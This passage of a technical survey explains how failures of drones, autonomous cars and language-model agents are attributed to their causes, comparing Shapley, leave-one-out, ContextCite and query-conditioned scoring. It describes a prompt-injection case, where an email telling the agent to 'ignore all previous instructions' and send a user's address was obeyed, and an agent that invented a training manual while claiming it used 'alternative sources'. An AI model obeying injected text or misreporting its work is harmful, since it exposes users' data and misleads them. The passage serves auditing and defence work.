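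Frozen replay and a closed-loop rerun give different results for wind 1. If the analyst removes wind 1 but keeps the recorded actions of 0, 0 and −0.2, the drone's positions are 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The final position falls by 0.4 metres, the full push of wind 1, and the drone doesn't crash. In a closed-loop rerun, the drone is centred at step 2, but the sensor error makes it appear 0.4 metres to the left, so the controller steers it to the right. Its positions are 0, 0.6 and 1.1, and it still crashes. The final position falls by only 0.1 metres because the controller had already corrected most of wind 1's push in the original run.

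The sensor errors score zero in frozen replay, like the sensor bias in the opening example. The crash then requires all three winds, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. An engineer who relied on these scores would have no reason to repair the sensor.

Longer runs need many more simulations. According to Summify, the lecturer says a 40-step run needs 40 factorial simulations, the number of possible orders, which is about $8 \times 10^{47}$. An exact calculation actually needs only one simulation per subset of steps, but that is still about a trillion simulations.

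Adaptive stress testing tends to find borderline failures because it gives no extra reward for a worse crash. In the corridor drone's most likely failure, the disturbances barely push the drone to the limit, so removing any one of the six prevents the crash. All six therefore get a Shapley value of 1/6, although wind 3 contributes 0.64 metres and error 1 only 0.01. For such failures, the miss distance or the final position is a more informative target than the crash itself.

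### Describing a whole class of failures

Scores for one run don't show which other runs would fail. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead search for a description of many failures at once. They write it in signal temporal logic, which combines comparisons such as "the wind is at least 0.5" with *and*, *or*, *not*, *always* ($\Box$) and *eventually* ($\Diamond$), each of the last two over a stated period. For the corridor drone, one such description is

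$$\varphi = \Box_{[1,3]}(w \ge 0.5)\ \wedge\ \Box_{[1,3]}(v \le -0.3).$$

In words, the wind is at least 0.5 and the sensor reads at least 0.3 too low throughout the three steps. In every run that fits this description, the drone goes more than 1.13 metres from the centre and therefore crashes. The recorded run doesn't fit it, because wind 1 was only 0.4. Such a description gives conditions that are sufficient for failure, but it doesn't cover every failure.

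Corso and Kochenderfer look for the description whose failures are most likely:

$$\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(\mathbf{x}) \mid \mathbf{x} \text{ satisfies } \varphi\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\mathbf{x}) = 1,$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the whole sequence of disturbances. They use genetic programming, which starts with 1,000 random formulas and improves them over 30 generations. In each generation, some of the best formulas survive unchanged, others have a part replaced at random, and others exchange parts with each other. To evaluate a formula, the program simulates several runs that satisfy it and averages their likelihoods, counting the safe runs as zero. A formula can therefore score well even if some of the runs that satisfy it are safe.

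The program turns each formula into limits on the disturbances at particular times, then samples disturbances within those limits, because waiting for random runs to satisfy a strict formula would take too long. "Always between steps 1 and 3" sets a limit at all three steps, while "eventually" sets one at a single step chosen at random.

One experiment tested a rule-based autonomous car turning left across the path of another car. Every 0.18 seconds, the other car carried on normally with probability 0.976. It sped up or slowed down moderately with probability 0.01 each. With probability 0.001 each, it sped up sharply, slowed down sharply, switched its turn signal or changed whether it would turn. In a second experiment, the car approached a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the disturbances varied continuously and were correlated over time.

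In the left-turn experiment, runs drawn from the best formula produced at least ten times as many failures as a baseline that chose all seven behaviours equally often, and those failures were more likely to occur in practice. But the comparison does not count the simulated runs used to find the formula. The search evaluates up to 30,000 formulas, with several runs for each. The baseline also made no attempt to learn which behaviours caused crashes.

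A condition in the best formula may not be a cause of the failure, because the objective also rewards likelihood. In the left-turn model, requiring the other car to carry on normally at one step raises the average likelihood by about 2.4%, even if that step is unrelated to the crash. Requiring it at 20 such steps raises the average by about 60%. An analyst can test a condition by dropping it from the formula and checking whether the sampled runs still fail.

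### Reproducing a failure and preventing it

Knowing a set of conditions that is enough to cause a crash helps a tester produce more crashes, but it may not show how to prevent the original one. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate kind of explanation for each aim. Its main example is a simulated car with a neural controller on a track with obstacles. Let $N$ be the set of obstacles, and let $y(C)$ be 1 if the car has the same crash when only the obstacles in $C$ are present.

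- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set $C$ with $y(C) = 1$. These obstacles reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set $D$ with $y(N \setminus D) = 0$. Removing these obstacles from the full track changes the outcome.

"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set has the same effect. In one of the paper's scenes, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient for the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because the other sufficient set remains. Removing 1 and 3 together does, so they form a necessary explanation, even though neither is necessary by itself.

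For the corridor drone, each sufficient explanation consists of the three essential disturbances (wind 2, wind 3 and error 3) plus either wind 1 or error 2. The necessary explanations are each of the three essential disturbances alone, and the pair of wind 1 and error 2. An analyst can derive one list from the other because none of the recorded disturbances ever helps to prevent the crash. Each necessary explanation is a minimal set that includes at least one member of every sufficient explanation. This shortcut can fail on the track, where an extra obstacle may cause the car to take a safer path. Yaacov and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of explanation as separate problems.

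They also use necessary explanations to define a score. An obstacle's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{|D_i|},$$

where $D_i$ is the smallest necessary explanation that contains obstacle $i$, or 0 if there is none. In the corridor run, the three essential disturbances each have a responsibility of 1, and wind 1 and error 2 each have 1/2. The ratio is two to one, whereas the Shapley values of 0.3 and 0.05 differ by a factor of six. Responsibility depends only on how many changes the easiest prevention requires, while the Shapley value depends on every combination. Responsibilities also don't add up to a fixed total.

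Finding these sets exactly takes too many simulations when there are many obstacles, so Yaacov and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles and rerun the car each time, 50 times in the main experiments.
2. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller such group.
3. Estimate each obstacle's responsibility from the smallest remaining group that contains it.
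4. Starting from the full track, remove obstacles in order of estimated responsibility until the outcome changes.
5. Search the removed obstacles for a smaller set that still changes the outcome.

If removing every movable obstacle changes the outcome, step 4 always finds an answer, and poor estimates only make the search longer. If step 4 removes $k$ obstacles, step 5 may have to check almost $2^k$ subsets, which probably explains why some searches took thousands of runs.

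The experiments covered 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles per track. The obstacle that the car hit stayed in place, because removing it would have been a trivial solution. On every type of track and for every number of obstacles, the approximate method needed fewer runs on average than an exhaustive search, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the average fell from 301 runs to 76, while on MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles it fell only from 340 to 324. The exhaustive search checks smaller sets first, so it finds a necessary explanation of the smallest possible size, whereas the approximate method may return a larger one.

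Yaacov and colleagues then used necessary explanations to find a similar scene in which the car avoids the crash. They allowed 400 runs per crash, using a third to find explanations and the rest to randomly move the obstacles in them. They compared this with random search, which changes the whole scene, and with DeCaF, which learns from simulated successes and failures where to search. On LiteRacer, their method and random search always found a solution, while DeCaF sometimes failed. On the harder MetaDrive tracks, their method had the highest success rate in every setting.

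Their solutions were also closer to the original scene in almost every setting. For example, on a short, narrow, winding LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. Changing only the obstacles in an explanation avoids many unnecessary changes. But the definition counts a crash into a different obstacle as a change in outcome, so a necessary explanation can replace one crash with another. An engineer who wants a safe run has to check separately that the new run doesn't crash.

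### Dividing responsibility among vehicles

Obstacles don't make decisions, but other drivers do. From the point of view of one car, another driver's move is a disturbance, and an investigator may want to divide responsibility for a crash among all the vehicles. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, do this with Shapley values. For each step of a recorded crash, they ask how likely the crash would have been if the vehicles in a group $C$ had acted as safely as possible at that step while the others did what they actually did. From the next step on, every vehicle acts as safely as possible. Adding up these probabilities gives

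$$u(C) = \sum_t \min P\bigl(\text{crash} \mid s_t,\ \text{vehicles outside } C \text{ act as recorded at } t\bigr).$$

Safer actions can only lower $u$, so the Shapley values $\phi_i$ are negative or zero. Dividing each one by their sum gives the degree of responsibility,

$$\psi_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j \phi_j},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Although it has the same name as the score used by Yaacov and colleagues, it is a different quantity, and these scores always add up to 1.

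Niu and colleagues tested the method on three crash types from the US road-safety agency, recreated in the driving simulator CARLA. In the first, a car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives beside it. The car that hits the pedestrian scores 1 and the other scores 0. In the second, a car making a U-turn collides with an oncoming motorcycle. The car and the motorcycle each score 0.5, and a third vehicle travelling in the motorcycle's lane and direction scores 0. In the third, a car leaves a petrol station and collides with a truck on the highway. The car scores 1 and the truck scores 0.

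The equal split after the U-turn is hard to interpret. According to Niu and colleagues, either the car or the motorcycle could have prevented the crash by stopping, but each would also score 0.5 if preventing it had required both. Necessary explanations would distinguish these cases by listing each vehicle separately in the first and the two as a pair in the second. The split also ignores who had the right of way, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller measure would need to account for law and convention.

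The truck's score of 0 depends on the assumption that it could only keep driving in its lane, and so could not have acted more safely. If the truck could have braked in time, it would have received part of the responsibility.

In the experiments, each vehicle's movement always matches its intended action, so at each step the crash is either avoidable or certain. The recorded actions can therefore affect the scores only at the step where the crash becomes unavoidable, as in TraceElephant's definition of a decisive step. A driver who speeds for a minute beforehand gets no responsibility for speeding if everyone could still have avoided the crash afterwards.

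Dividing by the total can also exaggerate the vehicles' role when chance is involved. If the safest possible driving would have lowered the crash probability only from 1 to 0.95, the vehicles' responsibility scores still add up to 1. If nothing the vehicles did could have changed the probability, the total is zero and the scores are undefined.

Each added vehicle makes the calculation much larger. The two-vehicle scenes took up to 3 seconds, and the three-vehicle scene took 88 seconds. For larger groups, Niu and colleagues first select the vehicles that could have lowered the crash probability by acting differently on their own. This saves time but has the same weakness as leave-one-out scores, because it discards any pair of vehicles that could have prevented the crash only by acting together. They also propose ignoring distant vehicles, and prove that the resulting error shrinks exponentially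 as the neighbourhood grows if the vehicles' influence on each other shrinks exponentially with distance.

### Would a careful driver also have crashed?

Someone testing an autonomous car may only need to know whether the car should have avoided a crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the agent rather than removing a disturbance. It attributes the crash to the tested car if a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided it in the same encounter. The idea comes from a UN regulation on automated driving.

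Whether an engineer attributes the crash to the drone depends on which controller they compare it with. In the corridor, the drone corrected half of the observed distance at each step. With the same winds and sensor errors, a controller that corrected all of it would have finished at 1.0 metres and avoided the crash, while one that corrected 80% would have finished at 1.08 metres and crashed. The engineer would therefore attribute the crash to the drone if they compared it with the first controller, but not if they compared it with the second.

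Xiao and colleagues use three reference drivers, which differ mainly in how hard they brake and how quickly they react. They also built CARS, which generates test scenes designed to produce crashes a careful driver would have avoided. At each moment, it selects the nearby vehicle that poses the most relevant threat. A neural network, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, then steers that vehicle into a conflict with the tested car.

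On urban driving data, the main reference driver would have avoided 88.7% of the generated crashes, and the other two 79.7% and 97.1%. All three would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and another 2.2% would have been avoided by none of them. For the remaining 24%, whether the crash is attributed to the car depends on which reference driver is used.

The main reference driver would have avoided 76.4% of crashes on Chinese highways but only 57.5% at German roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that braking resolves fewer conflicts on curved paths, where vehicles often approach from the side. Some of the roundabout crashes may therefore have been avoidable by steering, in which case the test would wrongly classify them as unavoidable.

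Generators that aim only for collisions produced a much smaller share of avoidable crashes. On urban data, the best of the three that Xiao and colleagues tested reached about half the share that CARS did. Counting every crash as a failure would overstate the tested car's failures, since a careful driver would also have crashed in many of those scenes. The 88.7% figure isn't an estimate of how often autonomous cars are at fault on real roads, because CARS deliberately creates crashes that a careful driver could avoid.

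## Attributing a language-model agent's action to its history

A language-model agent can take a questionable action in a run that everyone counts as a success, where the need for an explanation is less obvious than after a crash. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks about a delayed parcel. The agent immediately issues a refund, which may well please the customer. Its history includes a memory that earlier refunds earned high ratings, and this may have led it to refund someone who only wanted information. Methods that look for the error in a failed run don't apply, because this run didn't fail, but the company still needs to know which parts of the history led to the refund.

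### Components, sentences and the target

A component is one unit of the agent's history, such as a user message, a retrieved memory or a tool result. Qian and colleagues make every observation and every action a separate component, including the agent's written reasoning. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* joins each tool call to its result, so deleting a component never leaves a call without its result. An analyst may want to know which line of a long email mattered, so Qian and colleagues score the components first and then the sentences inside the highest-scoring ones. This saves computation, but it can miss an important sentence if the rest of its component has the opposite effect.

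The target is the log-probability of the action that the agent actually took. Let $a$ be the text of that action, made up of tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ (words or pieces of words), and let $C$ be whatever part of the history the model receives. Then

$$y(C) = \log p(a \mid C) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(a_j \mid C, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1}).$$

The analyst gives the model the history followed by the recorded action and reads off the probability of each token in the action. This takes one pass through the network and requires no sampling or simulator. To remove a component of the history, the analyst deletes its text.

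Differences in log-probability can be hard to interpret. A fall from −0.01 to −2.3 means the action's probability dropped from 99% to 10%. A fall from −10 to −18 is larger on this scale, but the exact text already had a probability below 1 in 20,000.

The target also depends on the exact wording. Suppose an agent confirms a refund either politely or curtly, each with probability 0.5, and the recorded confirmation is polite. Deleting a note about tone lowers the probability of the polite version to 0.01 and raises the curt one to 0.99. The log-probability of the recorded text falls by 3.9, although the agent issues the refund either way. Scoring only the tool call that issues the refund would avoid this. Qian and colleagues suggest other targets, such as similarity in meaning, but leave them for future work.

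When the analyst deletes a component, the later history stays as recorded. If an agent reads a malicious email and then writes that it should send the user's address, deleting the email leaves the agent's sentence in place. The score therefore measures something close to what Mahale calls a direct effect and misses the email's influence through that sentence.

### Four scoring methods

Incremental scoring reveals the history one component at a time and records how much each addition changes the target. For a history $H = (c_1, \ldots, c_n)$, the score of component $c_i$ is

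$$g_i = \log p(a \mid c_1, \ldots, c_i) - \log p(a \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}).$$

This is an asymmetric Shapley value that gives all its weight to one order, the order in which things happened.

With this target, the leave-one-out score is

$$L_i = \log p(a \mid H) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus c_i).$$

For single sentences, Qian and colleagues use a drop-and-hold score. Let $K$ be the history up to and including the component that contains sentence $s$. The drop measures how necessary the sentence is, and the hold measures how well it supports the action by itself:

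$$\text{drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid K) - \log p(a \mid K \setminus s), \qquad \text{hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid K).$$

Adding the two cancels the terms for the full text and leaves $\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid K \setminus s)$. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced this combination in *SelfCite* to improve the citations that language models attach to their answers. They kept the user's question and the answer so far in the input when computing the hold. The formula from Qian and colleagues removes everything except the sentence, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Tool calls rarely follow a single isolated sentence, so the model's probabilities for them in that setting may mean little.

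Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt LIME's approach to text, deleting random sets of sentences instead of hiding image segments. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, and let $p(v)$ be the resulting probability of the recorded text. The fitted model is

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The log odds on the left can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1. With $M$ random deletions, ContextCite chooses the weights that minimise

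$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\Bigl(\log\frac{p(v^{(k)})}{1-p(v^{(k)})} - b - \sum_i w_i v_i^{(k)}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The last term, a lasso penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero. This works well when only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common. In one of their examples, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

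### An account number given twice

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a builder and types the builder's account number. The agent retrieves a memory containing the same number, then makes the payment. The log-probability of the payment is −10 if the history contains neither copy of the number and −2 if it contains one or both.

| Method | User's message | Retrieved memory | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
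| Incremental | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| ContextCite, without the penalty | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Drop-and-hold, using the full history | 0 | 0 | −8 |

Incremental scoring gives all the credit to the first copy, so the two scores would be swapped if the agent had retrieved the memory before the user wrote. As with the two gusts, leave-one-out gives neither copy any credit, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. ContextCite's weights are similar to the Shapley values, and slightly larger only because it uses log odds. But its linear model predicts log odds of −8.0 with no copies, −3.9 with one and 0.2 with two, while the true values are −10, −1.9 and −1.9.

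Both copies score 0 under drop-and-hold, as they do under leave-one-out, but here 0 is a high score. An unrelated sentence scores −8 because the payment doesn't need it and it can't support the payment by itself, so both copies rank above irrelevant text. If the analyst ignores everything after the component in question, as Qian and colleagues do, the user's message scores 8 and the memory 0.

The incremental scores can be used to find where the number first appeared, but finding out whether deleting one message would have made the payment less likely requires leave-one-out. In this example, removing either copy alone changes nothing, while removing both lowers the log-probability by 8, so no method that adds up separate scores can predict the effect of every deletion.

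Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the same problem in long documents. In their test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as correct. They covered facts with grey boxes and asked four models questions that they had previously answered correctly. The models still answered 76–94% of the questions correctly when only the marked location was covered, but only 20–53% when every known copy was covered. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct in the first test but not the second, so testing one location would wrongly suggest that they didn't depend on the fact. The researchers tested each model on only 25 to 32 questions.

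Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models. With a copy present, the marked passage scored about a third as much as such passages did without copies, while all the copies together got about the full score. Agents' histories may contain even more repetition than documents, because agents restate requests in their reasoning and copy values into tool calls. An analyst can reduce the problem by finding the copies and deleting them together, although this doesn't show which copy the model used. In three models, covering the copies found by an automatic search achieved 78% of the additional effect of covering all the known ones.

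### Eight constructed runs

Qian and colleagues tested their two-stage method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same model to compute the scores. They designed seven of the runs and took the eighth from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agent behaved properly in four runs and did something undesirable, without any explicit error, in the other four. The refund example is not one of the eight.

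One of the undesirable runs involved prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A user asked a personal assistant to read the latest email about a project. The email contained a command to ignore all previous instructions and send the user's Amazon address details to an outsider, and the agent obeyed. The tool result containing the email got the highest component score. Within that result, the injected instruction scored much higher than the surrounding text.

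In another run, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In a third, a user asked for a training manual based on a particular report. The agent couldn't find the report but wrote the manual anyway and claimed to have used "alternative sources". The user's request scored higher than any search result, which suggests that the agent made up the manual from details in the request.

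The scores add little in the injection case, since anyone who read the email would suspect it. They are more useful for the chair and the manual, where the explanation is less obvious. However, the paper reports no reruns, such as one that removes the laptop story to check whether the agent then advises against the chair.

To compare methods, Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept only those that all five marked. The table shows how often a method's highest-scoring sentences included at least one of these.

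| Method | Top sentence | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-and-hold | 93.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 81.25% | 93.75% | 100% |
| ContextCite | 81.25% | 93.75% | 93.75% |

All these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the test probably covered 16 components. Drop-and-hold would then lead by two components in the first column, too few to establish that it is better. Requiring all five people to agree removes the sentences that were hardest to judge. The test also covers only sentences inside components that incremental scoring had already selected, so it can't show whether those were the right components.

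### A benchmark of 1,351 runs

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, published in August 2026, tests the choice of components on a much larger scale. Its 1,351 runs come from three collections of agent tasks, many of which include attacks. Each run is labelled with the component most responsible for the agent's behaviour. Language models helped write and check the labels, and people reviewed them.

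The benchmark distinguishes task-aligned actions, which advance the user's task, sometimes despite an injected instruction; unsafe actions, which are harmful; and safety refusals, in which the agent declines to do something. The table shows first-place accuracy, the share of runs in which a method gave the labelled component the highest score. It covers the 1,349 runs that both methods scored.

| Behaviour | Position of labelled component | Runs | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
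|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | Any | 409 | 0.621 | 0.372 |
| | Just before the behaviour | 117 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Earlier | 292 | 0.469 | 0.120 |
| Unsafe | Any | 531 | 0.341 | 0.541 |
| | Just before the behaviour | 189 | 0.413 | 0.852 |
| | Earlier | 342 | 0.301 | 0.368 |
| Refusal | Any | 409 | 0.154 | 0.697 |
| | Just before the behaviour | 205 | 0.180 | 0.946 |
| | Earlier | 204 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
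| All | Any | 1,349 | 0.369 | 0.537 |

The perfect scores are weak evidence of how well either method works. In those 117 runs, the agent typically acted right after the user's instruction, and only the system prompt came before the instruction. Each method therefore had to choose between two components, one of which was a general prompt that didn't mention the task.

Leave-one-out did better overall, but incremental scoring did better on task-aligned actions. The account-number example suggests a reason. The user's request is usually the labelled cause of a task-aligned action, and the agent's later reasoning and tool calls repeat much of it. Deleting the request therefore changes little, whereas incremental scoring gives the request credit for coming first. If this is right, leave-one-out should do worst when many steps separate the request from the action. Its accuracy in those runs was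 only 0.120.

The distances also give a simple baseline, a rule that always names the component just before the behaviour. It would be right in 511 of the 1,349 runs (37.9%). That is slightly better than incremental scoring overall, although incremental scoring does much better on task-aligned actions (62.1% against 28.6%). On refusals, the rule would be right in half the runs, compared with 15.4% for incremental scoring and 69.7% for leave-one-out.

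Some unsafe runs also have labels for two kinds of chain. An attack chain contains the components through which an attacker's influence spread, and an execution chain contains the steps by which the agent carried out the harmful action. Depending on the collection, leave-one-out ranked 64–90% of the execution-chain components in its top three, but only 21–29% of the attack-chain components. An engineer who used it to investigate an attack would therefore tend to find how the agent carried out the harmful action rather than how the attacker's influence reached it. Incremental scoring was less consistent and found 0–63% of the attack-chain components.

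### Attribution for an auditor's question

Which parts of the history explain an agent's action depends on what the auditor asks about it. When an agent cancels a flight, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it was allowed to cancel. The customer's first message explains where it got the reservation number. Labelling one main cause per action ignores this difference, so *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) includes the auditor's question in the input.

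Their September 2026 benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy governed an action, where a value in a tool call came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, and what led to an unsafe action. Each question has one labelled source, the point where the relevant information or instruction first took effect. GPT-5.6 proposed the labels and people checked them.

An auditor often has no access to the internals of the agent's model, so Liu and colleagues use three small open models as proxies, each with 2 or 3 billion parameters. The proxy reads the history and then a choice between the recorded action and an alternative. For a question about a reservation number, the alternative is to act without committing to that number. Let $J$ be the proxy's preference for the recorded action, measured as a difference in logits and averaged over both orders of the options. If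 $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ in the network, the token's weight is

$$w_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_1 \exp\!\left(\frac{R_i}{\tau}\right).$$

The first factor is the size of the gradient. $R_i$ measures how similar the token is to the main words of the question, and the constant $\tau$ controls how much that similarity counts. A component's score is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of the number of tokens, which reduces the advantage of long components. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas the deletion-based methods in the comparison needed about 41 to 64 forward passes.

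If all three proxies rank the same component first, the system selects it as the source. This happened for 38% of the test questions, and the choice was right in 77% of those cases. When the proxies disagree, another small model picks from their top three candidates.

On 1,041 test questions about runs by GPT-4.1, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time. The best of the larger models that simply read the history, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 61.2–67.8% and 57.3–63.6%, and the larger models tested were no longer the strongest available. The difference between the kinds of question is much clearer:

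| Question | Proxy system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

On questions about a value's origin, the system named a later mention of the same information in 73.3% of its errors. In one run, an agent found the postcode 77242 in a customer's old order at step 12, used it to change another order at step 17, and then updated the customer's account. The system named step 17 as the source. This is the same problem as with the account number, because neither the gradient nor the similarity to the question indicates which mention came first.

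The system's rankings do depend on the question. For 40 runs, Liu and colleagues kept the history and action the same and changed only the kind of question. They measured the mean reciprocal rank of the correct source for the original question, which is 1 if that source always comes first and 1/2 if it always comes second. The score fell from 0.671 to 0.355 after the change. The new rankings scored 0.695 when measured against the correct source for the new question.

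Liu and colleagues also ran the older methods on the proxies. With IBM's Granite model as the proxy, their method found the source 57.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for ContextCite and 32.5% for leave-one-out. With Qwen, leave-one-out was ahead, at 45.2% against 37.8%. The older methods aren't given the question, which probably explains some of the new method's advantage.

Incremental scoring with Granite ranked the source first for only 0.1% of the questions, but among the top three for 41.9%. The system prompt may almost always have come first, because describing the available tools makes any correctly formatted tool call far more likely than it would be with no context. The same effect could explain the poor results on refusals in the August benchmark, where the labelled component was often second or third.

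### The visible basis of an action

Liu and colleagues say their method finds the basis of an action in the visible record, which is distinct from its cause inside the agent's model. Suppose two agents produce identical records of the payment to the builder, but one copied the account number from the user's message and the other copied it from the memory. The proxies give both records the same scores because they receive the same text.

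Another of their experiments supports this distinction. They measured how often each proxy would have taken the same action as the agent, and found that closer agreement didn't consistently lead to better rankings. Two Granite models agreed with the agent less than the agent's own model did, but ranked the sources better. A proxy can therefore be good at tracing a reservation number through a record without making the same decisions as the agent. That may be enough for an auditor checking whether an action had a proper basis, but an engineer trying to change the agent's behaviour needs to know what the agent itself responds to.

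### What agreement with annotators shows

All three 2026 studies test their scores against labels that people or language models assigned after reading the record. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a model's statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. Someone who only reads the record can tell whether text supports a statement much more easily than whether it caused the statement.

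*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studied language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Up to 57% of the citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model hadn't relied on the document it cited. Such a citation can still be correct, because a model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree.

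An attribution method could match human annotations of an agent's actions without identifying what caused them. Suppose an agent refunds every customer who writes in capital letters. Its history also contains a memory of highly rated refunds, and annotators mark that memory as the reason. A method that ranks the memory first matches the annotations perfectly, but deleting the memory wouldn't stop the refunds.

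Annotators also disagree about what the record supports. In A³Bench, at least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the labels, in each case because another source was also plausible. Removing the flagged questions shrinks the proxy system's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 4.0 percentage points to 2.5. Weighting the four kinds of question equally as well puts Claude ahead, 66.4% to 65.0%.

How a benchmark was built can also affect its labels. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used 266 pairs of tasks from an existing safety benchmark to study which channels deliver the malicious instructions that agents follow. They concluded that the data couldn't separate the agents' responses from the effects of the benchmark's construction. For example, if a benchmark's designers put most attacks in emails, emails will be the most common cause of unsafe actions even if agents aren't especially vulnerable to them.

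### Predicting the effect of an edit

Scores can also be tested without annotators by checking whether they predict the effect of changing the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two such tests. The first applies the deletion test used for saliency maps to sentences, measuring the log-probability of the original response. The second deletes random sets of sentences, adds up the remaining sentences' scores for each set, and calculates the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities of the original response.

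Both tests used two small models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of question-answering and summarisation tasks. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and similarity in meaning. The second test favours ContextCite somewhat, because ContextCite's weights are fitted to the effects of random deletions. In a separate experiment with injected instructions, ContextCite gave the injection the highest score more than 95% of the time.

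These are good results for answers based on documents, but they concern the probability of a fixed text. To find out whether an agent would still issue a refund if its history were different, someone has to edit the history and let the agent act again. Shah's Causal Agent Replay can do this by rerunning an agent from a chosen step. It can resample an action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or switch to another model before continuing the run. Shah demonstrates the tool on a support agent that follows an injected instruction to issue a refund.

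None of the three 2026 studies reports rerunning the agent with edited histories. A direct test would separately edit the component that a method ranks first, the component that annotators chose and a random component. After each edit, it would sample the agent's next action perhaps 100 times and count how often the agent still took the original action. If editing the annotators' choice had no more effect than editing a random component, their label would be a poor guide to what the agent responds to, unless another copy of the same information remained in the history.

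Deleting a whole email to test the effect of an instruction injected into it also removes the information the user asked for, so the agent might act differently for that reason alone. Replacing only the instruction with an ordinary sentence about the project would be a fairer comparison. When testing a memory, the tester also has to change the database it came from, or the agent may retrieve it again.

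## What scores over inputs cannot establish

Editing an agent's history and letting it act again tests whether a score predicts the effect of that edit. An engineer may also want to know which of two gusts actually brought a drone down, or whether an agent pursues the goal it was trained for. More accurate scores don't necessarily help with these questions, which depend on facts that the scoring rules leave out.

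### Which gust caused the crash?

Suppose the biased drone from the opening example hits a wall during the first gust, before the second gust arrives. Without the first gust, the second would have caused the crash instead. Most people would say that the first gust caused the crash and the second didn't. But leave-one-out gives both gusts 0, and the Shapley value gives both 1/6. Both rules use only whether the drone crashes under each combination of bias and gusts, and those outcomes are the same whichever gust causes the crash.

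This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another can. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplifies a definition of actual causation that Halpern and Judea Pearl had developed for such cases. Actual causation concerns one particular event, such as this crash, rather than the general tendency of gusts to cause crashes. The definition requires a model, which consists of variables and equations that determine them. In the modified version, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

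1. Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ happened.
2. For some other value $x'$ and some set $W$ of variables, $\varphi$ would not have happened if $X$ had been $x'$ and every variable in $W$ had kept its actual value.
3. No smaller part of $X = x$ meets the first two conditions. ($X$ can combine several variables.)

When $W$ is empty and $X$ is a single variable, the second condition is a leave-one-out test. For the drone, let $B$, $G_1$ and $G_2$ stand for the bias and the gusts, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ record whether the drone hits the wall during the first or the second gust:

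$$H_1 = B \wedge G_1, \qquad H_2 = B \wedge G_2 \wedge \neg H_1, \qquad \text{crash} = H_1 \vee H_2.$$

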